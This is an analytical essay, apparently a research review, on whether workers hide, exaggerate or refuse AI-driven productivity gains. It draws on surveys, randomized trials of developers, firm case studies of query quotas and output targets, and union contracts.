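If workers put the saved time into other useful work, output per worker should rise by about as much as the time they report saving. Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check this because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022.

But flat output would not settle the question either, because output also stays flat when workers keep large gains as slack. How workers respond to a change in the reward for output would be more informative. If the reward rises, workers with three spare hours can use them to produce more, while workers who have saved no time would have to work harder.

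Small gains are also hard to detect in company accounts. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, studied employment at Danish firms that had started using AI. When they repeated the analysis with annual balance-sheet data instead of monthly payroll records, the range of plausible effects ran from about −8 to +5 percent, which is too wide to detect a 3 percent change in output.

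The other way to decide between the views is to ask people who have no reason to hide the time they save. The Danish survey comes fairly close, because workers gave their answers to the statistics office, which promised confidentiality, rather than to their boss. Someone who hides three hours a week from a manager could safely report them in the survey. Workers' reports of their own time are therefore the best evidence that gains were small, better than the pay records that made the study famous.

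The survey measured these savings crudely, though. Users reported whether they saved less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, or more than an hour per day of use, and Humlum and Vestergaard counted the top answer as 90 minutes. The office worker who saves three hours on one day each week would therefore count as saving 90 minutes, or 3.75 percent of a 40-hour week instead of 7.5 percent.

This can't conceal an enormous average gain. If everyone who gave the top answer used a chatbot every day and saved three hours each time, the average saving would rise from 3 percent to about 6 percent. For the true figure to be much higher, many workers would have to be hiding their savings from the statistics office too, or failing to notice them. The true figure could also be lower, since Humlum and Vestergaard cite research in which workers overestimated how much AI helped them.

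Some workers could also have large gains to hide even if the average gain is small. A third of the marketing professionals who used chatbots reported saving more than an hour per day of use, compared with 8 percent of the teachers. An employer with many marketers could be missing a large gain even if a school is missing almost none.

### How much has changed since 2024

The Danish survey answers are now two years old, and Humlum and Vestergaard have not published a newer estimate. The figures in their two papers, 2.8 and 3.0 percent, both come from the late 2024 survey, so the rise doesn't show that savings grew. About 80 percent of users then relied on ChatGPT, mostly to answer questions and draft text. AI agents can now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a worker who can hand over such a task has far more time to hide than most Danish users had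 in 2024.

AI use has also grown, with Cyprus Mail reporting that the share of euro-area workers who use it doubled from 26 percent in 2024 to 52 percent in 2026. The European Central Bank text reproduced by Human Progress reports that the median user saves three hours a week, about 7.7 percent of working time. That is more than twice the Danish average, but the two surveys asked different people different questions, and the Danish average includes people who had tried a chatbot only a few times.

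Newer Danish data suggest that some employers are already acting on the gains. Bonin and colleagues followed firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each with its own earlier employment trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen about 11 percent further below trend than at comparable firms that did not use AI. The whole difference came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time equivalent workers, which hired fewer people rather than laying workers off. If these firms need fewer new workers because AI saves time, their managers must know about at least some of the savings.

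However, Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the slowdown, since a firm may decide to hire less and use AI as part of the same plan. About half of the firms that used AI said it had not yet been profitable. Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots, but their records stop at the end of 2024, and the gap that Bonin and colleagues measured nearly doubled after its second year. Wages did not change at the firms that hired less, so a study of pay alone would not have detected the slowdown.

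## The view that workers overstate AI use and its benefits

Workers may also overstate how much they use AI and how much time it saves them. Some may wrongly believe that a chatbot saves them three hours on the weekly sales report, while others may claim savings they don't believe in because their boss rewards enthusiasm for AI. If workers give researchers the same answers, the estimate that AI saves 2.2 percent of American work hours is too high, and some of the hidden gains that employers look for don't exist.

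This view is more plausible now that many employers demand AI use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the online-store company Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Workers at a company like Coinbase may now risk their jobs by admitting that they don't use AI, whereas at many companies in 2023 it was risky to admit using ChatGPT.

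### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

The best-known evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them is a randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had spent years working on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each on average. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant.

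Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. After finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. In fact, the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The economists and machine-learning experts METR asked had expected time savings of nearly 40 percent.

Suppose a task would take 100 minutes by hand and, with the average slowdown, takes 119 minutes with AI. A developer who believes that AI cut the time by 20 percent must think the task would have taken 149 minutes without it. The Real-Time Population Survey asks how much longer the work would have taken without AI, and this developer would honestly answer 30 minutes, even though AI had added 19 minutes.

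These developers had no manager to impress. Their mistake is understandable, because they couldn't compare doing the same task with and without AI. Typing less may also feel like working faster, even if the time goes into reading and fixing the AI's code. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, so they read a lot of code that they then threw away.

METR's newer estimates point to a speedup instead of the slowdown it first found. It began a second round in August 2025 with newer tools and published estimates in February 2026. Tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial and 4 percent less for a larger group of new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain, ranging from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the recruits. METR thinks they probably understate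 the benefit, because some developers would not take on tasks that they might have to do without AI.

A returning developer who still believed in a 20 percent saving would therefore have been about right by then. The first trial is still good evidence that experienced people can misjudge their time savings by almost 40 percentage points, but it is weaker evidence that they always overestimate them. As the tools improve, someone who judged them a year ago could easily underestimate them now.

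Workers do notice some of the losses. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a survey of 2,037 American workers by the software company WalkMe, in which half said they had spent longer on a task with AI than it would have taken by hand. Those workers could have lost time on one task and still saved time over the year, so the result is little evidence of AI's average effect.

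Workers can also overstate the firm's gains even when they measure their own time correctly. Platformer describes "workslop", AI-generated material that looks like good work but doesn't help anyone finish the task, and cites a CNBC report that about 40 percent of it comes from colleagues and at least 16 percent from people higher up. Suppose the office worker saves three hours by sending out an unchecked sales report, and six colleagues each spend half an hour working out what it means. The worker can truthfully report saving three hours, even though the colleagues' lost time cancels out the saving for the firm.

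Some people take the gap between what workers and companies report as a sign that workers overstate AI's benefits. The Miami Herald covered a survey of 6,000 digital workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia by an institute that the AI company Glean sponsors. Three-quarters of individuals reported a boost in productivity, but only 13 percent of organizations reported significant business gains. These figures are hard to compare because the first includes boosts of any size, while the second includes only significant gains. The same pattern could also appear without exaggeration if workers kept the time they saved as slack.

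### Workers who admit to exaggerating

Several recent surveys have asked workers whether they exaggerate their AI use. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports one by Visier, a workforce analytics company, which questioned 1,000 American workers and released the results at the end of September 2026. Forty-eight percent admitted to exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders, and 45 percent felt under pressure to use AI tools. Andrea Derler, Visier's principal of research, said workers are more likely to exaggerate if their employer requires them to use AI, or if they feel their employer judges them on how they engage with it.

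The 48 percent figure combines use with expertise, and neither is the same as time saved. A worker who claims to be an expert at writing prompts may still report their hours accurately. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) describes employees lying about how much AI has helped them and feeling pressure to use it even when it slows them down, both of which matter more for productivity estimates.

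Workers can exaggerate how much they use AI and also hide the time it saves them. In Visier's survey, 24 percent named job losses among their top concerns and 13 percent named increased performance expectations. Someone with both worries might tell their boss they use a chatbot all day, to look up to date, but finish a sales report in two hours and not hand it in until five o'clock. The employer would then overestimate how much the worker uses AI and underestimate how much time it saves.

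Other surveys find exaggeration too, but the shares depend on what they ask about:

- **Skills.** GCheck's *The Automation Anxiety Report* (2026) surveyed 1,500 full-time American workers, of whom 63 percent had lied about their AI skills or exaggerated them. Employers make this easy, since 64 percent of the workers had never had those skills verified.
- **Any use at all.** Macao News' *A sixth of US workers pretend to use AI* reports on 1,047 full-time professionals surveyed by the hiring platform Howdy. A sixth of them pretended to use AI, while three-quarters said their employers expected them to use it.
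- **Use, up or down.** Fortune (2025) gives figures from an earlier WalkMe survey in which 28.4 percent of Generation Z workers exaggerated their AI use to some people and 13.5 percent downplayed it to others.

The companies behind these surveys sell products for hiring, training or managing staff, so they benefit if employers worry about faked skills. Even so, the WalkMe figures are useful because the company asked the same people about both exaggerating and downplaying, and twice as many young workers exaggerated as downplayed. But 62.6 percent of the young workers in the survey had also finished work with AI and pretended it was all their own effort. Many must therefore have both hidden their use of AI and overstated their knowledge of it.

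Pretending to know about AI may also be becoming less common. Lichtenberg reports that the share of workers who had done so in a meeting fell from 45.2 to 28.3 percent in WalkMe's newest survey. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, suggests that the drop reflects unearned confidence rather than progress. If he is right, some of these workers still overstate their knowledge but no longer realize it.

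Someone who tells a pollster that they exaggerate their AI use to their boss is being honest with the pollster. These surveys are therefore fairly good evidence that managers hear inflated accounts of AI use, but weak evidence that workers inflate their answers to researchers. An employer who asks staff about AI at a team meeting will probably hear a rosier answer than researchers get in the Real-Time Population Survey.

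### A company that required 200 queries a month

Usage logs can reveal exaggeration even if no one admits to it. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, obtained the text and time of every query that employees sent to an internal AI assistant at a large Chinese medical-device company. The assistant could search the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use it to produce a customer profile and sales pitch in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60. The company opened it to all employees outside production on March 1, 2025, but only 14.8 percent had tried it by the end of the month.

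On March 31, the chief executive's office ordered these employees, about 5,000 people, to submit at least 200 queries a month. According to *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), employees who submitted fewer than 180 got a formal warning the first time, and those who kept falling short were fined 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay.

The order did get people to try the assistant. By the end of April, 46 percent of employees had used it at least once, and by the end of June 59 percent had. The other 41 percent had still never submitted a query, despite the fine. Among employees who used it in a given month, 12 percent submitted exactly 200 queries and 95 percent submitted no more than 220. If people had used the assistant only when it helped them, their monthly totals would have varied with their work rather than clustering at 200. Employees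 also submitted more of their queries near the end of the month. Each working day in the first half accounted for about 3 percent of the month's queries, compared with 7 to 8 percent for each of the last few days.

Gong and colleagues counted a query as low quality if it was personal, unrelated to work, or an exact repeat of one the employee had sent earlier that month. A language model classified queries as work-related or not, and its classifications closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample of 1,000. Under the 200-query target, 31 percent of queries were low quality.

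The true share of quota-filling queries could be higher than 31 percent, because an employee who rewords an old question passes the repetition test, and one who asks about a product they already know appears to be working. It could also be lower, because some people repeat a question to get a better answer, and people ask chatbots personal questions even without a quota. If the 31 percent is accurate, 69 of every 100 logged queries were useful, so a manager who counted all of them would have overestimated useful AI use by about 45 percent.

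### What happened when the company halved the target

Employees complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July 2025 headquarters lowered the target to 100 without looking at what people were asking. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, which was very helpful for research because some branches treated the memo as binding while others waited for further instructions. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July and eight more by December. The other 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year.

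| Among employees who used the assistant that month | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted exactly the target number | 12% | 11% |
| Went more than 10 percent above the target | 5% | 25% |
| Share of their queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

Employees still aimed for the target, but more of them went past it, which suggests that they had their own uses for the assistant. The lower target may not have caused the improvement, since employees might have been learning to use the assistant better anyway.

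Gong and colleagues therefore used the difference-in-differences method to compare employees in branches that had switched with employees in branches whose target was still 200. The lower target reduced queries by 28.7 per employee per month, or about 30 percent. Repeated or off-task queries fell by 26.0, about 90 percent of the reduction. Useful queries fell by 2.7, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

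The company may still have lost some real use. The margin of error on the 2.7 runs from a loss of about 12 useful queries a month to a gain of about 6. When Gong and colleagues let each branch follow its own trend over time, the estimated loss of useful queries grew and became marginally significant. But queries with the top score for relevance to the employee's work rose by 11.5 a month.

Employees who had been submitting close to 200 queries cut back the most. Even people who had chosen to try the assistant before there was a quota sent fewer repeated or off-task queries once the target fell, so quota-filling wasn't confined to people who disliked AI.

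The company also had monthly sales figures for just over 500 of its salespeople, and their sales rose 7 percent after their branch switched. In their earlier case note, Gong, Li and Pu found that salespeople who submitted more queries sold less, while those who submitted more work-related queries sold more. That was only a correlation, and a salesperson having a slow month may have more time to fill a quota. The comparison between branches is better evidence because the timing of each branch's switch seems to have depended on headquarters' vague memo, not on anyone's sales.

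Several checks suggest that the branches would have followed similar paths if none had switched. Branches that switched resembled those that didn't, and their trends did not differ beforehand. Neither staff characteristics nor earlier AI use predicted when a branch would switch. Gong and colleagues also shuffled the switching dates 1,000 times, and the shuffled dates rarely produced effects nearly as large as the real ones. However, these checks cannot rule out that a branch manager who relaxed the quota also relaxed other paperwork in the same month.

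The size of the sales increase is harder to believe than the increase itself. If each pointless query takes a minute, sending 26 fewer saves less than half an hour a month, or about a quarter of one percent of a 170-hour working month. The time saved can hardly explain a 7 percent rise in sales by itself. Salespeople may have rushed to fill the quota in the last days of the month, when they also needed to close orders, but Gong and colleagues couldn't separate this explanation from others. The sales data also come from only eight branches, and the margin of error covers increases from roughly 1 to 14 percent.

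The study covered one company with its own AI assistant and an unusual fine. All branches started the 200-query mandate together, so we can't know from the study what would have happened without it. Useful queries were probably much rarer before the mandate, since hardly anyone was using the assistant. The mandate seems to have produced both real and fake use, and halving it removed mostly fake use.

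### From leaderboards to caps

People in the technology industry call quota-filling "tokenmaxxing", after tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies bill for. According to the Miami Herald article, Silicon Valley companies had spent six months urging employees to use AI as much as possible. But during 2026, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and others moved from leaderboards that ranked staff by AI use to caps on that use.

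Quota-filling costs much more with AI agents than with a chatbot, because a programmer can leave several agents running all night instead of typing each pointless question. Even ordinary use has become expensive. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending on the coding agent Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At that rate, a company with 1,000 developers would pay over $10 million a year, and a leaderboard that ranked them by AI use would reward the developers who spent the most.

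The caps are only weak evidence that much of the earlier use was quota-filling, because a company whose staff used AI productively might also cap it if the bill grew faster than the benefit.

Caps also change how to interpret usage logs. A worker with a limited allowance has reason to save it for tasks where AI helps, so each logged query is more likely to be useful. But some workers will switch to personal accounts when they reach the cap. A company's logged AI use could therefore rise during 2026 because of a leaderboard and fall because of a cap, while the time AI saves hardly changes.

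### A company that ordered its developers to double their output

The strongest evidence against the view that mandates mainly produce fake results comes from a mid-sized business software company that set a target for output. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told developers to double their productivity within a year using AI. The company would measure productivity by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes accepted into the product. It paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools.

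He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company reached its target in the tenth month, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise.

AI may not have caused all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at about the same time, so it could come from better AI models and automated code review or from something unrelated to AI. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates for the effect of starting to use AI, and one of these was not statistically significant.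 Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The most intensive users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, but this may be because productive people use AI more.

A developer who wants to reach a target for pull requests without doing more work can split one change into several small ones. He and colleagues looked for this and for other ways to game the count:

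- **Timing.** Developers who were gaming the target should have started soon after the order, whether or not they used AI. But output rose only about 10 percent with the order itself. Most of the growth came after each developer began using AI, and it increased with use.
- **Size.** Splitting makes pull requests smaller. Instead, the median size rose from 35 to 61 lines of code, and the share with 10 lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points.
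- **Type of work.** Developers didn't pad the count with routine maintenance. New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole.
- **Working time.** Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the increase.

These checks are good at detecting the ways people gamed pull requests before AI, but less good at detecting new ones. An AI agent can write a long, impressive-looking feature that nobody needs almost as easily as a short one, so larger pull requests are no longer strong evidence of more useful work. He and colleagues say their checks don't measure the value of the added code.

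The flat rate of reversals is also less reassuring than it sounds, because humans reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a human commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. If they miss the kinds of mistakes that AI makes, the company may not find out for a long time.

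Even with these doubts, the whole increase is hard to explain as pretense. But the company had nearly ideal conditions, so most employers should expect a smaller one. Output rose by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain that was not statistically significant. The METR developers worked on mature projects, which may be one reason AI slowed them down.

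The study also offers a rough test of whether developers were hiding time. If they had a lot of slack in June 2025, they could have met much of the new target by using it, without first learning anything. The small change at the time of the order suggests that they had little. But developers who understood the ratchet effect would have used their slack gradually, since a team that doubles its output in a month can expect to be told to double it again.

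### Targets for use and targets for output

The medical-device company rewarded staff for typing queries, while the software company asked developers for finished work. An employee can meet a target for AI use without benefiting from it, and may even lose time doing so. It is much harder to double the number of accepted code changes without producing more code. An output target also gives workers a reason to use the time they save, whether or not they report it.

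Suppose the employer of the worker with the five-hour sales report requires 200 chatbot queries a month. The worker can send the queries and still hand in the report at five o'clock, and the employer learns nothing about the three free hours. If the employer instead asks for two reports a week, the worker can write both in four hours, and the employer learns that this is possible. But if the second report isn't worth reading, it is as useless to the company as the queries were.

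A target for output can also shift work onto people it doesn't cover. The software company's count of merged pull requests reflected the faster coding but not the extra work for reviewers. It also excluded the cost of AI tools per pull request, which rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026.

Employers often count AI use because they can't easily count anything else. The medical-device company had monthly sales figures for its salespeople, but Gong and colleagues had no comparable measure for its engineers, technical support staff or administrators. Many office jobs lack such a measure. A manager who is under orders to show progress with AI, but can't tell how much an administrator produces in a month, will find it easier to ask for 200 queries.

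## The view that refusing AI tools is reasonable

Some workers refuse to use AI, and many unions object when employers introduce it without negotiating first. They argue that a worker can understand AI tools well and still have good reasons to refuse them.

Refusing AI differs from hiding it because a worker who refuses has no AI use, method or saved time to conceal. If the worker with the weekly sales report refuses to use a chatbot, the report really does take five hours. Secretly using one would save three hours, which the employer could in principle discover. A worker who refuses can still hide the reason, for example by complaining about the chatbot's mistakes when the real worry is losing the job.

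Refusal can also be reasonable for the worker without being good for the firm. A worker who turns down a good tool to protect their job may be acting sensibly, but the refusal costs the firm money. If a tool makes staff's reports worse, however, the employer should be glad when they turn it down.

### Four reasons to refuse

Sometimes the tool does the job badly. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) describes how the news organization Politico introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without its union's permission. The reporters forced management into arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. Phillips' *What We're Reading* quotes a report that the newspaper company McClatchy used an AI tool to rewrite a local story about a man who takes his golden retriever out in a motorcycle sidecar. The new version no longer carried the original writer's byline, and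 a colleague of the writer found it "choppy and charmless".

A tool that usually works can still waste time if checking it takes too long. Suppose the office worker spends half an hour getting a draft of the sales report from a chatbot and an hour and a half checking it. A share p of the drafts turn out so bad that the worker has to write the whole report by hand after all. The average time per report is then

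2 + 5p hours,

which beats five hours only if p is below 60 percent. If checking takes four hours, the chatbot saves time only if p is below 10 percent. Workers whose mistakes are expensive, such as lawyers and nurses, have to check more carefully, so they can reasonably refuse a tool that suits a marketing writer. AI slowed down the experienced programmers in METR's 2025 trial, so a programmer who refused those tools would have made a better choice than most of the people using them. But the tools have improved a lot since then, and a worker who last tried one in 2023 has little basis for refusing it now.

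Another reason to refuse AI tools is that workers risk losing their jobs while the firm keeps the gains. In an annual survey by the AI company Writer (2026), 69 percent of executives said their company was laying people off because of AI. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* cites polling in which 78 percent of respondents said workers should share in the profits AI creates.

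However, fear of losing a job doesn't by itself explain refusal. A purely self-interested worker could secretly use a chatbot to finish a five-hour report in two hours and keep the other three. Refusing protects them better than secret use only if the employer would find out, perhaps because the company's chatbot records every query, or if using the tool would help the firm learn to do without them. Even then, one person's refusal does little to stop the firm from automating the job, because colleagues can use the tool instead. The person who refuses bears all the risk of being fired for a small chance of saving everyone's job. This gives workers who fear for their jobs a reason to bargain as a group.

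Finally, AI can take away the skill or meaning in a job. LAist quotes a Hollywood writer who said of AI that "every writer I know loathes it". Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) found that 43 percent of the most advanced users said they intentionally do some work without AI to keep their skills sharp, compared with 30 percent of other users. Employers may benefit too, since someone who always has a chatbot write their sales reports may eventually stop noticing its mistakes.

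Surveys rarely separate these reasons. Sanders (2026) reports a February Gallup poll in which many workers who didn't use AI said they preferred to work without it, objected to it ethically or worried about data privacy. Workers who said they preferred to work without AI could have had any of the four reasons.

### Open refusal and minimal compliance

Fortune (2026) reports a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, which sells software that helps companies get staff to use new technology. Fifty-four percent of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand, and another 33 percent hadn't used AI at all. Fortune attributes this to fear of what happens when AI "works too well". But the 54 percent may include people who wrote one email by hand and used AI for everything else, and some of the 33 percent may have no AI tools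 or no use for them.

The same survey gives at least as much support to the view that the tools are bad. Fortune reports that 9 percent of workers trusted AI for complex, business-critical decisions, compared with 61 percent of executives. Eighty-eight percent of executives thought their employees had adequate tools, but only 21 percent of workers agreed.

Records of what people do are better evidence of refusal than surveys are. At the Chinese medical-device company, about two in five employees still hadn't used the assistant three months into the mandate, despite the fine, and others filled the quota with pointless queries.

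### What counts as sabotage

The claim that nearly a third of employees sabotage their company's AI plans comes mainly from Writer's surveys. Most of what Writer counted as sabotage in 2025 was unauthorized AI use or failing to report a leak, and relatively little was resistance to AI.

Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions, Tension & Sabotage* (2025) gives the details. Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 800 executives and 800 employees, and 31 percent of the employees counted as saboteurs. The behavior included:

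| What employees said they did (2025) | Share |
|---|---|
| Put company information into an unapproved AI tool | 27% |
| Used AI tools that their employer doesn't permit | 20% |
| Knew about an AI security leak and didn't report it | 16% |
| Tampered with performance metrics, did poor work on purpose, or refused AI tools, output or training | about 10% |

The first two rows describe shadow AI. An employee who pastes sales figures into a personal chatbot account may be breaking a rule out of enthusiasm for AI. Only the last row describes people working against AI, and it combines open refusal with deliberate sabotage, so at most about 10 percent sabotaged the tools. TechRepublic nevertheless reported that all 31 percent had admitted to refusing to use AI tools or their output.

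Writer also asked, "What are the main reasons you're working against your company's generative AI strategy?" Someone who used a banned chatbot to finish work faster is unlikely to think of that as working against the strategy.

In the 2026 survey, 29 percent of employees counted as saboteurs. The sample was 1,200 employees in the United States and Europe who already used generative AI at work, so it could include users who refused a particular tool but not people who never use AI. Writer's press release gives examples of sabotage, such as using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI, but not the question that employees answered. The question is hard to guess because Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) also says that 35 percent of employees had put proprietary information into public AI tools. If all of them had counted as saboteurs, the total would have been at least 35 percent.

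The small fall from 31 to 29 percent is weak evidence of a decline because, according to the Star's *Survey* (2025), the first sample was entirely American. The rise among young workers from 41 to 44 percent is also doubtful because the 41 percent in Writer's 2025 report covers millennials and Generation Z together, while the 44 percent covers Generation Z alone.

*Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports the reasons the 2026 saboteurs gave. Thirty percent feared that AI would take their job, 28 percent worried about its security risks, 26 percent thought it reduced their creativity or value, and 26 percent blamed a badly executed company strategy. The saboteurs were 29 percent of employees, so only about 9 percent of all employees said they were sabotaging AI to protect their jobs. Security worries also don't explain one behavior counted in the headline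 figure, pasting company data into a public chatbot, since someone worried about leaks has no reason to do that.

Angelo also reports that some employees admitted to making AI look less effective by tampering with performance reviews or deliberately producing little. This directly distorts productivity data, because the employer sees a smaller gain than the tool could provide. But these surveys give no separate figure for how many employees do this.

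### What unions ask for

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, does not ask its members to refuse AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* (2025) describes how new technology could make work better and safer, and asks for workers to have a say from research and development onward. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reports that leaders at the federation's June convention opposed a moratorium on building data centers.

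AFL-CIO's *New Polling* reports no question about refusing or avoiding AI tools, although people sometimes cite the federation's April 2026 poll as evidence that workers resist AI. The polling firm David Binder Research asked people whether they supported various protections, and a worker could want all of them and still use a chatbot every day. People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI* reports that 95 percent wanted a human to make the final decision on anything affecting a worker's employment, and 94 percent wanted employers to tell workers if AI is monitoring them. Only 7 percent of those with jobs said their employer had told them how or when it uses AI to monitor them.

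According to People's World, the sample was 1,164 registered voters, including 364 extra union members, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives a sample of 1,588, but a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.5 points, so 1,164 is probably right. Registered voters include retired people, and few people would oppose being told they are under surveillance. The 7 percent figure is more useful than the 94 percent figure because it describes what employers do.

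### How resistance ended in Hollywood and elsewhere

AI was one of the issues in the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union. Michigan Public (2023) reports that 99 percent of voting members approved the contract that ended it. The Writers Guild of America West's *Know Your Rights* (2026) explains its AI rules:

- A company can't require a writer to use AI, but a writer may choose to if the company consents.
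- A company must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- Text written by AI doesn't count as literary material, so a company can't give someone an AI-generated screenplay and pay them only a rewrite fee.

The last rule deals with a version of the ratchet effect. Without it, a studio could have a chatbot produce a bad screenplay, then pay a writer the lower fee for what amounts to writing a new one. Since the rule is in a contract with the whole industry, writers don't have to trust each studio's promises.

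Under the contract, a writer who uses AI without the company's consent still has a reason to hide it, because that use breaks the agreement.

Both sides kept these terms without another strike. The Associated Press (2026) reports that 90 percent of voting members approved a new agreement in April 2026. According to the WGA, the agreement runs until May 2030, preserves the 2023 protections, and requires companies to notify the union if they license writers' work to train commercial AI systems.

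Other recent agreements deal more directly with the risk of losing a job. WGA East (2026) announced a contract at CBS News 24/7 that lets staff decline a byline when the company uses AI and requires the company to pay one and a half times the usual severance to anyone it lays off because of AI. AFT, a teachers' union, quotes a 2026 memorandum in which Eastern Illinois University promises that no union-represented jobs will end through layoffs "as a direct result" of generative AI. Under that wording, a university could still use AI, wait a year and blame layoffs on its budget.

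Employers have reasons to resist such promises. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom whose staff authorized a five-day strike, told Columbia Journalism Review that it is too soon to know how the tools will develop, which makes commitments in a multiyear contract risky. This resembles Laffont and Tirole's explanation of why organizations can't promise to keep targets unchanged.

Few American office workers have a union to negotiate for them. According to Axios, unions represent 36 percent of workers in education, training and libraries, but only 4.4 percent in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance. In the Danish survey, chatbots saved software developers far more time than teachers. If the same is true in the United States, union contracts mostly protect workers who have little saved time to conceal, while most programmers have far more and must decide alone whether to refuse the tools,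 disclose the time they save or keep quiet.

### Employers who dismissed people for refusing

The best-known dismissals took place at IgniteTech, a business software company. *This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Eric Vaughan, the chief executive, decided in early 2023 that generative AI was an "existential" change and replaced most of the workforce, which he thought did not support it. In June 2026, Vaughan told Fortune that those workers had refused to embrace AI despite a year of training, including a quarter in which the company set aside one day a week for it.

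SightsIn Plus reports that engineers resisted most and that technical staff were skeptical about what AI could do. They may have been right, since the models of 2023 were far worse at programming than today's. According to Vaughan, some employees refused to take part and others undermined the projects, but we don't know how many did so or how many would have changed their minds. Vaughan said he would do it again, but Business Today's *'I do not recommend that at all'* (2025) quotes him advising others against it.

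Coinbase also dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI, and more employers may follow. In Writer's 2026 survey, 60 percent of executives planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use it. But EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* reports that only 27 percent of employees thought refusing could get them fired. Either many workers underestimate the risk or many executives won't carry out the layoffs they say they plan.

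### Do employers lose much when workers refuse?

Employers reply that refusal wastes real gains and leaves the firm behind its competitors. In Writer's survey, the heaviest users said AI saved them nearly nine hours a week, while slow adopters reported saving two. Eighty-seven percent of executives said these "super-users" were at least five times as productive as employees who don't embrace AI.

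These two claims are inconsistent. Someone who saves nine hours in a 40-hour week and spends them all on work does what would once have taken 49 hours. Someone who saves two does 42 hours' worth. The super-user does about 17 percent more, not five times as much. Some super-users may have been better workers to begin with, and executives may be exaggerating. Writer sells AI to companies, so it benefits if they believe the larger number.

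Super-users were also about three times as likely as slow adopters to have received both a promotion and a raise in the past year. This shows that refusing AI can hurt a worker's career, but it is weak evidence that refusing hurts the firm. In the same survey, 77 percent of executives said they wouldn't consider promoting people who refuse to become proficient in AI, so some employers may be rewarding AI use itself.

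The employer's argument is much stronger in some jobs than in others, and a blanket rule that everyone must use AI doesn't account for the difference. A developer who refused AI at the software company that ordered its staff to double their output was probably giving up a lot. A teacher who refused it in Denmark in 2024 gave up an average of about 17 minutes a week, so dismissing them would have gained the school almost nothing.

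Some refusal is also inertia. Many employees at the Chinese company tried its assistant only after the mandate and then found uses for it, so their earlier reluctance was probably not a considered judgment. But employers have cheaper ways to get people to try a tool than firing them, and few seem to be trying hard. Fortune cites a Deloitte study in which executives spent 93 percent of their AI budgets on technology and only 7 percent on helping staff adopt it.

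### Self-protection or sound judgment

A worker who wants to protect their job can say that the chatbot makes too many mistakes, and an employer can dismiss a fair complaint about mistakes as fear. Changing one thing at a time and seeing who starts using the tool can separate workers who are protecting their jobs from those who object to the mistakes.

| Why the worker refuses | If the tool gets better | If the employer guarantees jobs |
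|---|---|---|
| It does the job badly | Refusal falls | No change |
| Checking takes too long | Refusal falls if less checking is needed | No change |
| Fear of losing the job | No change, or refusal rises | Refusal falls |
| Loss of skill or meaning | No change, or refusal rises | No change |

Workers could refuse AI tools more often as the tools improve, because a chatbot that writes perfect sales reports is a bigger threat to the person who writes them now. An employer could test this by randomly giving some teams a better tool, some a job guarantee, some both and some neither. Workers would have to believe the guarantee, or it would seem to have no effect even if they all feared for their jobs.

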